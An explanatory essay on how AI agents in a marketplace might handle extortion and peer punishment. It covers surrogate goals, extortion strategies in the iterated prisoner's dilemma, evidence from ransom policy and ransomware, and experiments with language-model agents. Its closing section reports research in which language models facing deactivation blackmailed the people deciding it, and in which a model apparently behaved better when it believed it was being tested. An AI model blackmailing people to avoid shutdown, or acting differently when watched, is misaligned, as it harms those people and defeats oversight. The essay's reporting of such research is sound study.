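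The methods ranked differently on side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, and the model was supposed to behave as before. The three-step procedure shifted its choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 points, and simple instructions by more than 10 when the model answered without reasoning first. The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability, and it is the paper's preferred method overall.

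The paper appeared in April 2026, but its results come from old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus), and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. That model refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. The researchers changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour, since a model that ignores all threats already treats real and surrogate ones alike.

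The tests also used fixed texts as threats instead of a real opponent, so they can't show whether an agent in Alice's position would accept the substitute. Each surrogate threat also had an obvious real counterpart. The paper acknowledges that the match is harder to define when a threat would draw in a third party, or when the target could do something other than give in or refuse, such as running its own advertisements in reply.

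### Peer sanctions without the damage

Surrogate goals might also let peer sanctions keep their influence without harming anyone's principal. This is an inference, because the paper studies individual threats, not groups that police themselves. Suppose a peer could object to the purchasing agent's conduct by giving up 1, the same amount it loses by slowing the orders, in a way that benefits nobody. The agent would treat each objection as if the retailer had lost 3. If a peer objected to the flooded queue, the agent would stop flooding it, just as it would after a delay. If the agent refused, the peer would lose 1 each round of the standoff and the retailer would lose nothing, whereas they lose 4 between them when the delay is real.

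A price-floor demand would also keep its influence, because in both cases the agent weighs an imagined loss of 3 against a real loss of 2. A surrogate goal makes punishment less harmful but does not help the agent distinguish extortion from enforcement.

The retailer might also be tempted to cheat by quietly removing the surrogate goal. It would gain from this because, once a refusal no longer exposes it to any real loss, L is 0 and it always does better by refusing than by complying. Peers that suspected the removal would go back to slowing the orders. The designer would then have to convince the peers that the agent will keep responding to them, which is the reverse of the usual task. Harmless objections would also be easier to overlook. A late delivery alerts the retailer that something is wrong, for instance that its agent has started flooding the queue on its own, while an objection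 does so only if someone passes it on.

Many punishers would have no interest in the substitute. A rival that wants to finish ahead of the retailer gains nothing by giving up its own money, and an angry competitor may want the retailer to suffer. A peer that wants to frighten onlookers could use the substitute only if the onlookers had the same surrogate goal. The remaining peers punish to change the agent's conduct, and a credible refusal would deter most of them anyway. The surrogate goal would help most with those that have already committed to punishing every refusal, provided that their commitment lets them accept the harmless substitute.

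## What happened where extortion was refused

People have refused extortion in laboratory games, and governments have refused it in kidnappings. Both settings offer evidence on whether refusal deters extortion and what harm follows when it doesn't, though neither is much like a market of AI agents.

Most of the games are repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs as the CliqueBot example (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Because the same two players keep meeting, either can punish the other by defecting in the next round.

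### Extortion without a threat

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player can extort another in this game just by choosing when to cooperate. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that they proved a player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, even if it looks only at the outcome of the previous round. For an extortioner, the relationship is

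extortioner's payoff − P = χ × (target's payoff − P)

where P is what each player gets when both defect, here 1, and χ is the extortion factor, which is larger than 1. Whatever a player earns above P is its surplus. If χ is 4, the extortioner's surplus is four times the target's, whatever the target does.

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, give the general recipe. One version with χ = 4 works as follows:

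- After both players cooperated, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/17, or about 65 percent.
- After it defected and the target cooperated, it cooperates with probability 8/17, or about 47 percent.
- After any round in which the target defected, it defects.

If the target always defects, both players get 1. If the target always cooperates, the extortioner defects in three rounds out of seven and averages 3.86, while the target averages 1.71. The target can't earn more by playing any other way, and whenever it raises its own payoff, it raises the extortioner's by four times as much. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports Press and Dyson's conclusion that such a strategy always dominates an opponent that adapts to maximise its own payoff. The adaptive agents that Weis and colleagues trained a second agent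 to exploit were in much the same position.

Extortion does badly when everyone tries it. If two players both use χ = 4, each one's surplus has to be four times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Each gets 1 a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that a successful strategy meets copies of itself more often as it spreads, which limits how far extortion can spread. Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners never meet each other. A marketplace where suppliers deal only with retailers might have that structure. Within a single population, *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that related strategies that forgive defections do best in all but the smallest groups.

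### Making a fair split the extortioner's best offer

Press and Dyson's result assumes that the extortioner's strategy is fixed and the target adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse this. They look for fixed strategies a target can use to lead an extortioner who wants the highest payoff to offer a fair split, and they call these "unbending". Against an unbending player, the extortioner's payoff is highest at χ = 1 and falls as χ rises. At χ = 1 the extortioner copies the other player's last move, and both players get 3.

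One unbending strategy is the PSO Gambler, named after particle swarm optimisation, a search method that improves many candidate solutions at once. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes how this and similar methods were used to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. The PSO Gambler always cooperates after both players cooperated, 52 percent of the time after only the other player defected, 12 percent of the time after both defected, and never after it alone defected.

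The table gives average payoffs per round, calculated from the formulas in Chen, Geng and colleagues' paper.

| χ | Extortioner against a full cooperator | Full cooperator | Extortioner against the PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 1.84 | 1.08 |

A larger χ raises an extortioner's payoff against a target that gives in completely, but against the PSO Gambler, raising χ from 1 to 4 cuts the extortioner's payoff by more than a third. The Gambler often responds to a defection by defecting, the extortioner then defects too, and both defect in about two-thirds of rounds.

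The extortioner still finishes ahead of the PSO Gambler in every row after the first, so an unbending player doesn't win the match. It makes winning less profitable than sharing. An extortioner is sure of at least matching its opponent only if

T + S > 2P

where T is what a lone defector gets and S is what the other player gets. With the usual payoffs this holds, since 5 is more than 2. If T + S is less than 2P, an extortioner can finish behind a player that uses Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after getting 3 or 5 in the usual version of the game and otherwise changes it. Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, an earlier version of their paper, list this strategy among the unbending ones.

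Unbending players still respond to what other players do. The PSO Gambler's next move depends on what the other player just did, and it cooperates fully with a partner that does the same. A player that always cooperates is unresponsive, and it is also the extortioner's best victim. A player that always defects can't be exploited, but a fair partner would soon stop cooperating with it. An unbending player keeps its rule for responding even against an extortioner that never changes, where switching to full cooperation would earn it 0.49 more a round.

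Holding to the rule helps a player only if the extortioner adapts. Suppose an extortioner with χ = 4 gives up after ten rounds and splits fairly from then on. By then the unbending player has lost about 4.9 compared with a player that gave in, but it now gains about 1.3 more a round, so it recovers its loss in about four rounds. If neither side ever changes, they are in a milder version of the standoff between committed agents, where the target gets 1.22 a round and the extortioner 1.88 when each could get 3.

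The PSO Gambler would be a poor model for a commercial agent in one respect. It never cooperates after a round in which it alone defected, so if it defected once by accident against a partner that always cooperates, it would exploit that partner indefinitely.

Chen, Geng and colleagues also studied whole populations. They placed 100 players on a grid, where each played against its four neighbours. When a player died, its neighbours competed to fill the space, and those with higher payoffs were slightly more likely to succeed. They calculated that in a population of only full cooperators and extortioners using χ = 4, extortioners would make up 44 percent in the long run. With PSO Gamblers added, extortioners fall to 25 percent, while full cooperators make up 36 percent and PSO Gamblers 39 percent. Much of this fall comes from adding a third strategy, which would cut the extortioners' share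 from a half to a third even if payoffs made no difference. The Gamblers' own effect is smaller but persists however large χ becomes. As χ grows, the extortioners' share approaches half without Gamblers but only about 28 percent with them.

### People who refuse at their own expense

People often resist extortion rather than maximise their own payoff. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players. Participants facing extortion refused to cooperate fully, which reduced the extortioner's earnings more than their own.

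*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment of this kind, in which participants didn't know that they were playing a computer program. They would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whether the program was generous or extortionate. Doing so was also the fairest choice against the generous program, but it led to the most unequal result against the extortionate one. The reanalysis casts doubt on the idea that people simply learn to maximise their own payoffs. A concern for fairness can therefore work as a commitment even if nobody announces it.

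Refusal made extortion less profitable than generosity in the 2014 experiment, but making extortion unprofitable doesn't always stop it. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes 49-round games between people, some of whom could win a €10 bonus by doing better than their co-player. Co-players often defected against those who played extortionately. Excluding the bonus, extortionate players earned significantly less than generous players did in games without one, but the bonus made extortion profitable.

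Refusal did not discipline the extortioners. They returned their partners' cooperation no more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and when the bonus was available on only one side, they returned it less often. This fits the earlier evidence on rivalry and shows why Chen and Fu's result depends on an extortioner that cares only about its payoff in the game itself.

Unequal power also favours extortion. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortionate strategies emerged readily once players differed in strategic power. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) conflicts with the 2014 experiment, as its title indicates. People's resistance to extortion therefore doesn't defeat it in every version of the game.

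Making strategies visible can help the extortioner as well as the target. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, the second player in an unequal repeated game chose how often to cooperate. When first players could observe this probability instead of just the outcomes, they cooperated more with extortionate second players, as long as those players cooperated more than 75 percent of the time in one version of the experiment and more than 50 percent in another. Targets evidently accept a visible demand more readily when it leaves them a reasonable share.

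### Do no-concessions policies deter kidnappers?

In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Within hours of hearing this, the kidnappers killed two American diplomats and a Belgian official. Refusing such demands became general American policy, which officials have defended mainly as a way to deter future kidnappings.

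In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) finds little evidence that the US policy of refusing concessions to kidnappers deters them. He reviews case studies from the 1970s by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, along with later research and counts from the Global Terrorism Database. The database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (data for 1993 are missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Jenkins sees no clear pattern in these figures. He also finds no correlation between countries' policies and the nationalities of hostages. Americans were the most frequent victims, followed by 149 Britons, although both governments refuse to pay. Kidnappers took 143 French and 108 German citizens, whose governments are widely presumed to pay.

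The raw numbers can't show whether refusal deters kidnappers. Kidnappings of Americans average about eight a year. If they happened independently at that rate, the annual total would typically vary by about three in either direction by chance, enough to hide a moderate deterrent effect in any short period. The totals also depend on how many people of each nationality are within reach of kidnappers, and Americans travel and work almost everywhere.

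Jenkins's explanations of why the policy might fail correspond closely to the premises of the deterrence argument. Some kidnappers may not know the policy, such as the remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, who carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings. Others may not believe it, because the United States has broken it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon, and the kidnappers there took more people while they released others. Many may not care about the policy because they can seek money elsewhere. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the kidnappings, and most appear to have been criminal gangs that would take money from a family or an employer instead. Terrorists may also want publicity, a shield against air strikes, or concessions from some other government.

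Early case studies show that a government's refusal can achieve little by itself. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969. More kidnappings followed and the demands grew, until the government agreed to release 70 prisoners for the Swiss ambassador in 1970. Uruguay refused such demands, but kidnappings continued there too. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to corporate executives, whose companies paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Kidnappings declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes mostly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. He concludes that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduce kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does.

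### The evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates how concessions to kidnappers affect the number of later kidnappings. It uses a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can shift at dates estimated from the data. The paper applies this model to three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

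They find that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more from 1978 to 2013. They argue that refusal prevented an 87 percent increase in the typical kidnapping rate for the United States and Britain after 2001.

This is compatible with Jenkins's finding that kidnappings of Americans never visibly declined, because a policy can prevent an increase without causing a fall. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. The two groups of countries also differed less than one would expect if one group always refused and the other always paid. Jenkins reports from the study that kidnappers obtained concessions in about 11 percent of American cases and 10 percent of British cases from 2001 to 2013, compared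 with about 24 percent for the countries that reportedly paid. Families, companies and other governments can pay even when the hostage's own government refuses.

The estimates don't prove that concessions caused the extra kidnappings. A group that grows stronger may both kidnap more people and negotiate more successfully, which could make concessions look more dangerous than they are. Jenkins calls the findings robust but wants a closer look at other circumstances that may have affected the results. He notes, for example, that al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa may have found continental Europeans easier to reach than Americans or Britons.

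The clearest sign that kidnappers choose their victims by nationality has the same problem. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that of 53 hostages whom al-Qaeda's official branches took over five years, a third were French and only three were American. Kidnappers may have avoided citizens of countries whose governments don't pay, or there may have been few Americans in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara where many of these kidnappings took place. Counting the travellers of each nationality who were within the kidnappers' reach would help to separate the two explanations.

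### What refusal costs after a capture

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorist, militant and pirate groups after 2001. Among those held by jihadist groups, 81 percent of hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 25 percent of Americans and 33 percent of Britons.

These figures cover what happens to people after kidnappers capture them. They don't measure deterrence, which concerns how many people are captured. A refusal policy could prevent most kidnappings and still have a very low release rate. New America examines deterrence separately by comparing the numbers taken from each country and, like Jenkins, finds no clear link with ransom policy.

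If these release rates held under each policy, 75 of every 100 hostages would not go free under refusal, compared with 19 under concessions. Refusal would have to prevent about three-quarters of kidnappings to leave as few people unfreed as concessions would. Even if concessions raised kidnappings by 87 percent, the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates, kidnappers would take 187 people instead of 100 and fail to free about 36 of them, still fewer than the 75 under refusal.

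This comparison is rough and makes refusal look worse than it is. It attributes the whole difference in release rates to policy, although jihadist groups had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons while the United States and Britain were at war with them. Jenkins cites figures suggesting that the captor's identity matters a great deal, with jihadist captors murdering 32 percent of their British hostages and other captors murdering 6 percent. The comparison also leaves out what kidnappers buy with ransom money and the harm to hostages who are eventually freed.

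France provides some evidence that policy matters too. In 2010 its government decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 deaths of French hostages in New America's data followed the failed rescue that marked this change. But some of those hostages died in raids or in reprisal for them, so the deaths partly reflect the rescue attempts, not just the refusal to pay. France also continued to pay in some cases.

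### Newer evidence from West Africa

Kidnappers in the Sahel mostly targeted Westerners until the end of the 2010s. They then turned to local civilians, finding other people who would pay, as kidnappers had in Argentina. ADF Magazine's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026) attributes the change to a marked fall in the number of foreigners living or travelling there. A drop in kidnappings of Westerners would therefore be poor evidence that refusing ransom had worked.

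Large ransom payments apparently continue. In *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry*, Walther and Laskaris report an allegation that the United Arab Emirates paid $50 million and supplied military equipment in October 2025 to free Emirati hostages in Mali.

Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga (2025) studied what two jihadist groups did after receiving ransoms, using data from 2017 to 2023. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises their work. They compared the change in one group's attacks in the 90 days after it received a ransom with the change in the other group's attacks over the same period, which removes trends that affected both groups equally. After two ransoms, the group that received the money carried out more attacks or more intense ones. The cases are few, and the study measures attacks, not kidnappings. It supports the concern that ransoms finance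 violence but does not test whether refusal deters kidnappers.

An earlier review of 20 countries by Jessica Davis and Alex Wilner found that what governments did in private often differed from what they said in public (abstract at Insight Threat Intelligence). In three case studies, the relationship between ransoms and later attacks varied considerably.

### Ransomware, where refusal helps other victims

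For ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the evidence on refusal is mostly theoretical. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) models criminals who choose the most profitable ransom given how many victims would pay it. In this model, criminals demand less and make less profit when fewer victims would pay. Backups have the same effect, because a victim with a copy of the files has less reason to pay.

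For example, suppose criminals infect 100 victims and must demand the same amount from each. Half would pay up to $1,000, and the other half up to $400. Demanding $1,000 earns $50,000 and demanding $400 earns $40,000, so the criminals demand $1,000. If 30 of the victims who would have paid $1,000 commit to refusing, the higher demand earns only $20,000 and the lower one earns $28,000. The ransom falls to $400, and the other 20 victims who would have paid $1,000 save $600 each. Refusal has less effect when it comes from victims who would have paid less. If 30 of the victims with the $400 limit had refused instead, the criminals would have kept demanding $1,000 and earned as much as before.

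A victim who refuses to pay bears the loss of its own files, while much of the benefit of refusing goes to others. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* finds that victims who consider the effect on others are less willing to pay. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) predicts that payments will encourage future attacks, but it infers this from data on kidnapping, where concessions have that effect, and does not show it for ransomware.

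Governments can try to make everyone refuse extortion by banning payment. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed kidnapping ransoms for a time, with little apparent effect. He warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground and turn victims' families into criminals. A ban on ransomware payments could face the same difficulty if companies can pay secretly, although companies keep accounts that regulators can inspect, so they may be easier to monitor than families.

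### What carries over to AI agents

The ransom evidence probably understates how well refusal could deter peers in a marketplace. Kidnappers often seize whoever is available and learn their hostages' nationality later, if they care about it. A peer that slows the purchasing agent's orders knows which agent it is dealing with and can look up how that agent responded before. The two also interact every round, as players do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a peer that misjudges the agent soon finds out. The advantage is smaller where agents can easily change identities, because a record of refusal helps an agent only if peers can link the record to it.

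A designer can also make the agent's policy clearer than the American one. Jenkins describes the American policy as having so many exceptions, for prisoners of war, private ransoms and concessions by other governments, that outsiders might reasonably see it as inconsistent. The purchasing agent's rule could be short and public, and its designer could stop the agent from making exceptions.

Secret payments are harder to rule out. allAfrica's *Sahel* observes that governments eventually both refuse and pay, without always revealing what happened. The retailer could likewise give in privately while its agent refuses in public. A shared log of orders and prices would expose some concessions, since a retailer that follows a price floor has to charge the higher price publicly. The log would not show payments made outside the marketplace.

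The games suggest a further defense that hostages' governments mostly lack, which is to withdraw cooperation that the extortioner wants. The PSO Gambler makes extortion unprofitable this way. The purchasing agent could do something similar with its trade in surplus stock, which is worth 3 a round to each peer. If it stopped trading for one round with any peer that slowed its orders, slowing them would cost the peer 4 instead of 1. By Roberts's condition, the peer would then profit only if the agent yielded more than two times in three, up from one in six. The retailer would lose its own share of that trade, and a peer that took the pause as an attack might retaliate. But the agent would resume trading as soon as the peer stopped slowing its orders, which gives the peer a reason to stop that refusal alone does not.

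## What a group loses when punishment no longer changes behaviour

A victim who refuses to pay ransomware criminals can help other victims, because criminals who expect fewer payments may demand less. Refusing to yield to fair punishment hurts others instead. If the purchasing agent keeps flooding the queue and its peers give up punishing it, the retailer keeps the benefit and everyone else waits longer. In Roberts's simulations, cooperation never became established when defectors didn't respond to punishment.

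### Why every agent wants to be the exception

Suppose five agents each start a round of the public goods game with 1 unit, and the pot is multiplied by 3. Each unit in the pot returns 0.6 to every member, so an agent that contributes its unit loses a net 0.4, while the other four gain 2.4 between them. The table shows each agent's gain beyond its starting unit if nobody punishes anyone.

| Agents that refuse | Gain for each contributor | Gain for each refuser | Total gain for the group |
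|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 5 | – | 0 | 0 |

An agent gains 0.4 more by refusing than by contributing, however many others refuse. But if one contributor gives up 0.2 to take 0.6 from a lone refuser, the refuser gains 1.8 instead of 2.4, and a sanction-sensitive agent would rather contribute and gain 2. If all five agents are sanction-sensitive, the threat alone can keep them contributing.

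Suppose one designer commits its agent to refusing to contribute, and the others stop punishing it because punishment can't change its conduct. That agent gains 2.4. But the other four designers have the same reason to commit. If two agents refuse, each of them gains 1.8, which is less than the 2 that every agent gains when all contribute. If all five refuse, nobody gains anything. So a commitment that helps one agent harms the whole group, including that agent's own principal, if every designer makes it.

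The table also assumes that the remaining members keep contributing, but many people contribute only if others do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested whether language models behave this way by telling them the others' average contribution and asking how much they would contribute. The 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave on average, depending on its settings. This is close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more.

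In the five-agent example, suppose each of the other four contributes its whole unit when everyone else does, and contributes 0.6 less for each unit that the others' average falls. If one agent refuses, the four eventually settle at about 0.73 units each. The group's total gain drops to about 5.8, compared with 8 in the table, and the refuser gains only about 1.75, less than it would have gained by contributing. In this example, a lone refuser does worse than it would by contributing once the others reduce their contributions by more than about 0.44 for each unit that the average falls.

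It is unclear whether AI agents would cut back like this in practice. In the repeated game, the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose from round to round, whereas people's usually decline. If other agents don't react to a refuser, the refuser does better and the group loses less.

### What newcomers learn from sanctions

Sanctions can also teach agents a group's rules. An agent that joins a marketplace may not know what its peers object to, but it may be able to see whom they punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn this way. Each agent learned separately but could see every sanction in the group, and used these sanctions to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. It also had a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. Shared norms emerged in populations containing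 these agents. The researchers note that sanctions may be the only public information available when agents can't share their rewards or the rules they act on, which would be normal among competing retailers.

Newcomers can still learn what the group disapproves of if an agent that refuses to yield is still punished by its peers. If its peers give up, as Tang and colleagues' Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation agents do, newcomers see the conduct go unpunished and may classify it as acceptable. The designer of an unyielding agent wants its peers to give up, so newcomers lose this lesson when the design succeeds. This is an inference, since Vinitsky and colleagues' abstract agents had no reason to give up on a particular target.

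Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later studied norms among language models in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. They simulated ten agents that fish in a shared lake and don't know exactly how their actions affect their payoffs. The agents can punish one another by giving up some of their own payoff. They can also learn from how others fare and choose a common rule about fishing.

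Before using language models, Gupta and colleagues tested the simulation with simple rule-based agents and switched punishment off at round 15. Cooperation then collapsed faster and the fish ran out sooner. These agents change mainly by copying others that have done better. When one compares itself with another, it copies with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ × (the other's payoff − its own payoff)))

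where δ measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. With δ = 1 and the payoffs in the five-agent example, a contributor that compares itself with a lone, unpunished refuser copies it 73 percent of the time. Suppose the four contributors instead spend 0.5 between them to take 1.5 from the refuser. The refuser then gains 0.9 and each contributor about 1.28, and the chance of copying falls to 41 percent. Punishment can therefore keep a behaviour from spreading even if the target never changes, provided that the punishers don't stop.

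Gupta and colleagues didn't run their language models without punishment, so it is unclear whether the groups needed it. The researchers did find that a shared rule helped. Groups that voted on a rule lasted about 27 rounds on average, out of a maximum of 50, while groups that could neither vote nor learn from one another lasted about 16.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) provides more direct evidence that language models can learn a group's expectations without much punishment. Twelve agents, using four small models, played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. After each round, agents rated the others in their group. A bad rating made an agent less likely to be grouped again with the agent that gave it, and an agent with bad enough ratings could lose its place in the game.

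Agents that contributed less than their groupmates got worse ratings and fewer opportunities, but their next contributions hardly changed. The estimated effect was 0.068, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. When agents could also discuss what to do, there was an additional effect of 0.390. Asking agents what others usually contributed and what they ought to contribute, and including the answers in later prompts, raised contributions in all four models by between 0.58 and 1.39 tokens out of 10.

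Muralidharan and colleagues also replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers that thought the proper contribution was half of what the group thought it was. Newcomers that arrived at round 20 had almost adopted the group's standard within five rounds, but some of the difference remained after the same time when they arrived at round 10. Discussion helped the groups recover more than the ratings did.

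An agent that ignores peer penalties could still learn the rules from the reasons its peers give. But discussion may pass on a bad rule as easily as a good one. By the last rounds, 98 percent of messages in these discussions expressed agreement, and 95 percent recommended leaving contributions as they were.

### How people change after punishment

The case for agents that change their behaviour when punished depends on punishment improving conduct. In many experiments, people cooperate more when punishment is possible. But Raihani and Bshary warn that this doesn't show that punishment reforms the people who receive it. Someone who contributes more after being punished may just be responding to higher contributions from the rest of the group.

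Experiments with two players can separate the effect of punishment from the effect of a partner's cooperation. In studies that Raihani and Bshary review, whether a defector cooperated in the next round depended heavily on whether its partner had just cooperated. Once researchers accounted for this, punishment had no additional effect. In other experiments, people cooperated less after a punishment.

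In one experiment, the threat of punishment increased the number of free-riders. Total contributions still rose, because larger contributions came from people who were willing to cooperate if others did. Raihani and Bshary suggest that the threat may have reassured those people more than it changed the free-riders. If so, one agent that never yields may do little damage as long as its peers still expect punishment to keep everyone else cooperating, but it would do more if its success convinced them that punishment no longer worked.

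Harsher punishment doesn't reliably work better. Raihani and Bshary cite laboratory experiments in which only light punishment worked, and others in which defectors were no more likely to change when a powerful partner punished them than when a weak one did. A study of more than 100,000 people convicted of violent crimes found that prison was no better than probation at preventing reoffending.

If people only weighed the penalty against the benefit of breaking the rule, a larger penalty should work at least as well as a smaller one. Raihani and Bshary suggest that people often see punishment as morally dubious, so using or threatening it can destroy goodwill that would have led to cooperation. A light punishment might destroy less goodwill while still showing that the group objects, although the experiments don't establish that explanation.

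Light punishment also reduces the group's total payoff by less. In the five-agent example, each extra contribution is worth 2 to the group. A punishment that takes 0.2 from the punisher and 0.6 from the target destroys 0.8, so the group gains if it leads to an extra contribution more than 40 percent of the time. A punishment that takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target destroys 4, so it must lead to two extra contributions for the group to break even. Raihani and Bshary report that punishment often lowers groups' total payoffs.

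A meta-analysis of experiments in 18 societies found that the possibility of punishment increased cooperation more in wealthier, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. Most experiments that find an overall benefit from punishment prevent retaliation, either by changing the groups each round or by hiding who punished whom. Punishment might work less well in a market where the same agents meet repeatedly and can identify each other than in those experiments.

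### How language models respond

Experiments with language models give mixed evidence, partly because few measure what an agent does after a peer punishes it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let seven agents choose each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Their design follows an experiment with people, in which almost 93 percent of participants were choosing the group with punishments and rewards by the end, and participants contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20. People apparently learned that they did better where others could punish them.

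Some language models produced similar results. Agents based on Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions in nearly every round and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. But they gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and agents based on GPT-4o almost never punished. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The threat of punishment may have kept these models contributing, or they may have cooperated for other reasons.

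Models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering generally cooperated less. Agents based on one of them, o1-mini, contributed 5.4 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time. They contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69 percent of their decisions. One explanation o1-mini gave for contributing nothing was that its group had no way to enforce cooperation. This suggests that o1-mini took sanctions into account and avoided them by joining the other group. Agents that respond to punishment can still escape it this way, so a group can't rely on punishment if agents can easily leave.

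These results are from early 2025, and two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and the version of o3-mini with the most reasoning, had only one run each. Other versions of o3-mini kept contributing similar amounts whatever happened. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better reasoning always makes models less cooperative. It also didn't measure how the agents changed after a punishment.

The small Qwen 2.5 models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* contributed slightly less when punishment was possible. In the comparison experiments, people contributed about 15 tokens out of 20 in the last round with punishment, and only about 3 without it. The models differed from people partly because they still contributed between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens without punishment, so there was less of a decline for punishment to prevent.

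Three of the models tended to punish high contributors, so an agent that tried to avoid punishment would contribute less and leave the group worse off. Two of these models already showed this tendency in the first round, before anyone had received a punishment to retaliate for. Punishment of high contributors can't explain the whole fall in contributions, though, because contributions fell most in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally.

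The wording doesn't seem to explain the fall either. Calling the punishments "fees", "points" or "deductions" changed the contributions, but not in a consistent way across model sizes. The software also recorded any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the models may have punished more than the results indicate.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a run in which punishment did help. Without punishment, the agents' contributions fell from 46 percent of what they had to zero over five rounds. With it, contributions rose from 49 to 56 percent after the first round and stayed there, with no further punishment needed. We would expect this from agents that respond to sanctions, but it is a single run, and the difference from the Qwen results could be due to the model, the instructions or chance. The two results are at least compatible, since punishment can help more when a group's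 cooperation would otherwise collapse.

### Audits are different from peer punishment

Larger models seem to respond to the prospect of an audit. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1) in scenarios where models facing deactivation had blackmailed the people making the decision in earlier research. In each model's instructions, the researchers included a probability, from 0 to 95 percent, that someone would audit its conduct. As the probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models mentioned the probability more often in their written reasoning.

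This is better evidence about leading models than experiments with small ones, although developers have since released more capable models. It is still weak evidence about peer punishment. An auditor has authority over the model, and the warning comes in the instructions, before the model acts. A peer has equal standing, may have its own interests and often punishes after the model has acted. A model could take the threat of an audit seriously and still ignore pressure from a competitor.

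Some of the reduction may also not be a response to the risk of getting caught. When the researchers told the models that the scenario was a test, without mentioning a high chance of audit, Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as it did when an audit was very likely. Mentioning an audit may have led it to treat the scenario as a test. This explanation fits Opus 4 less well, because telling it that the scenario was a test made little difference.

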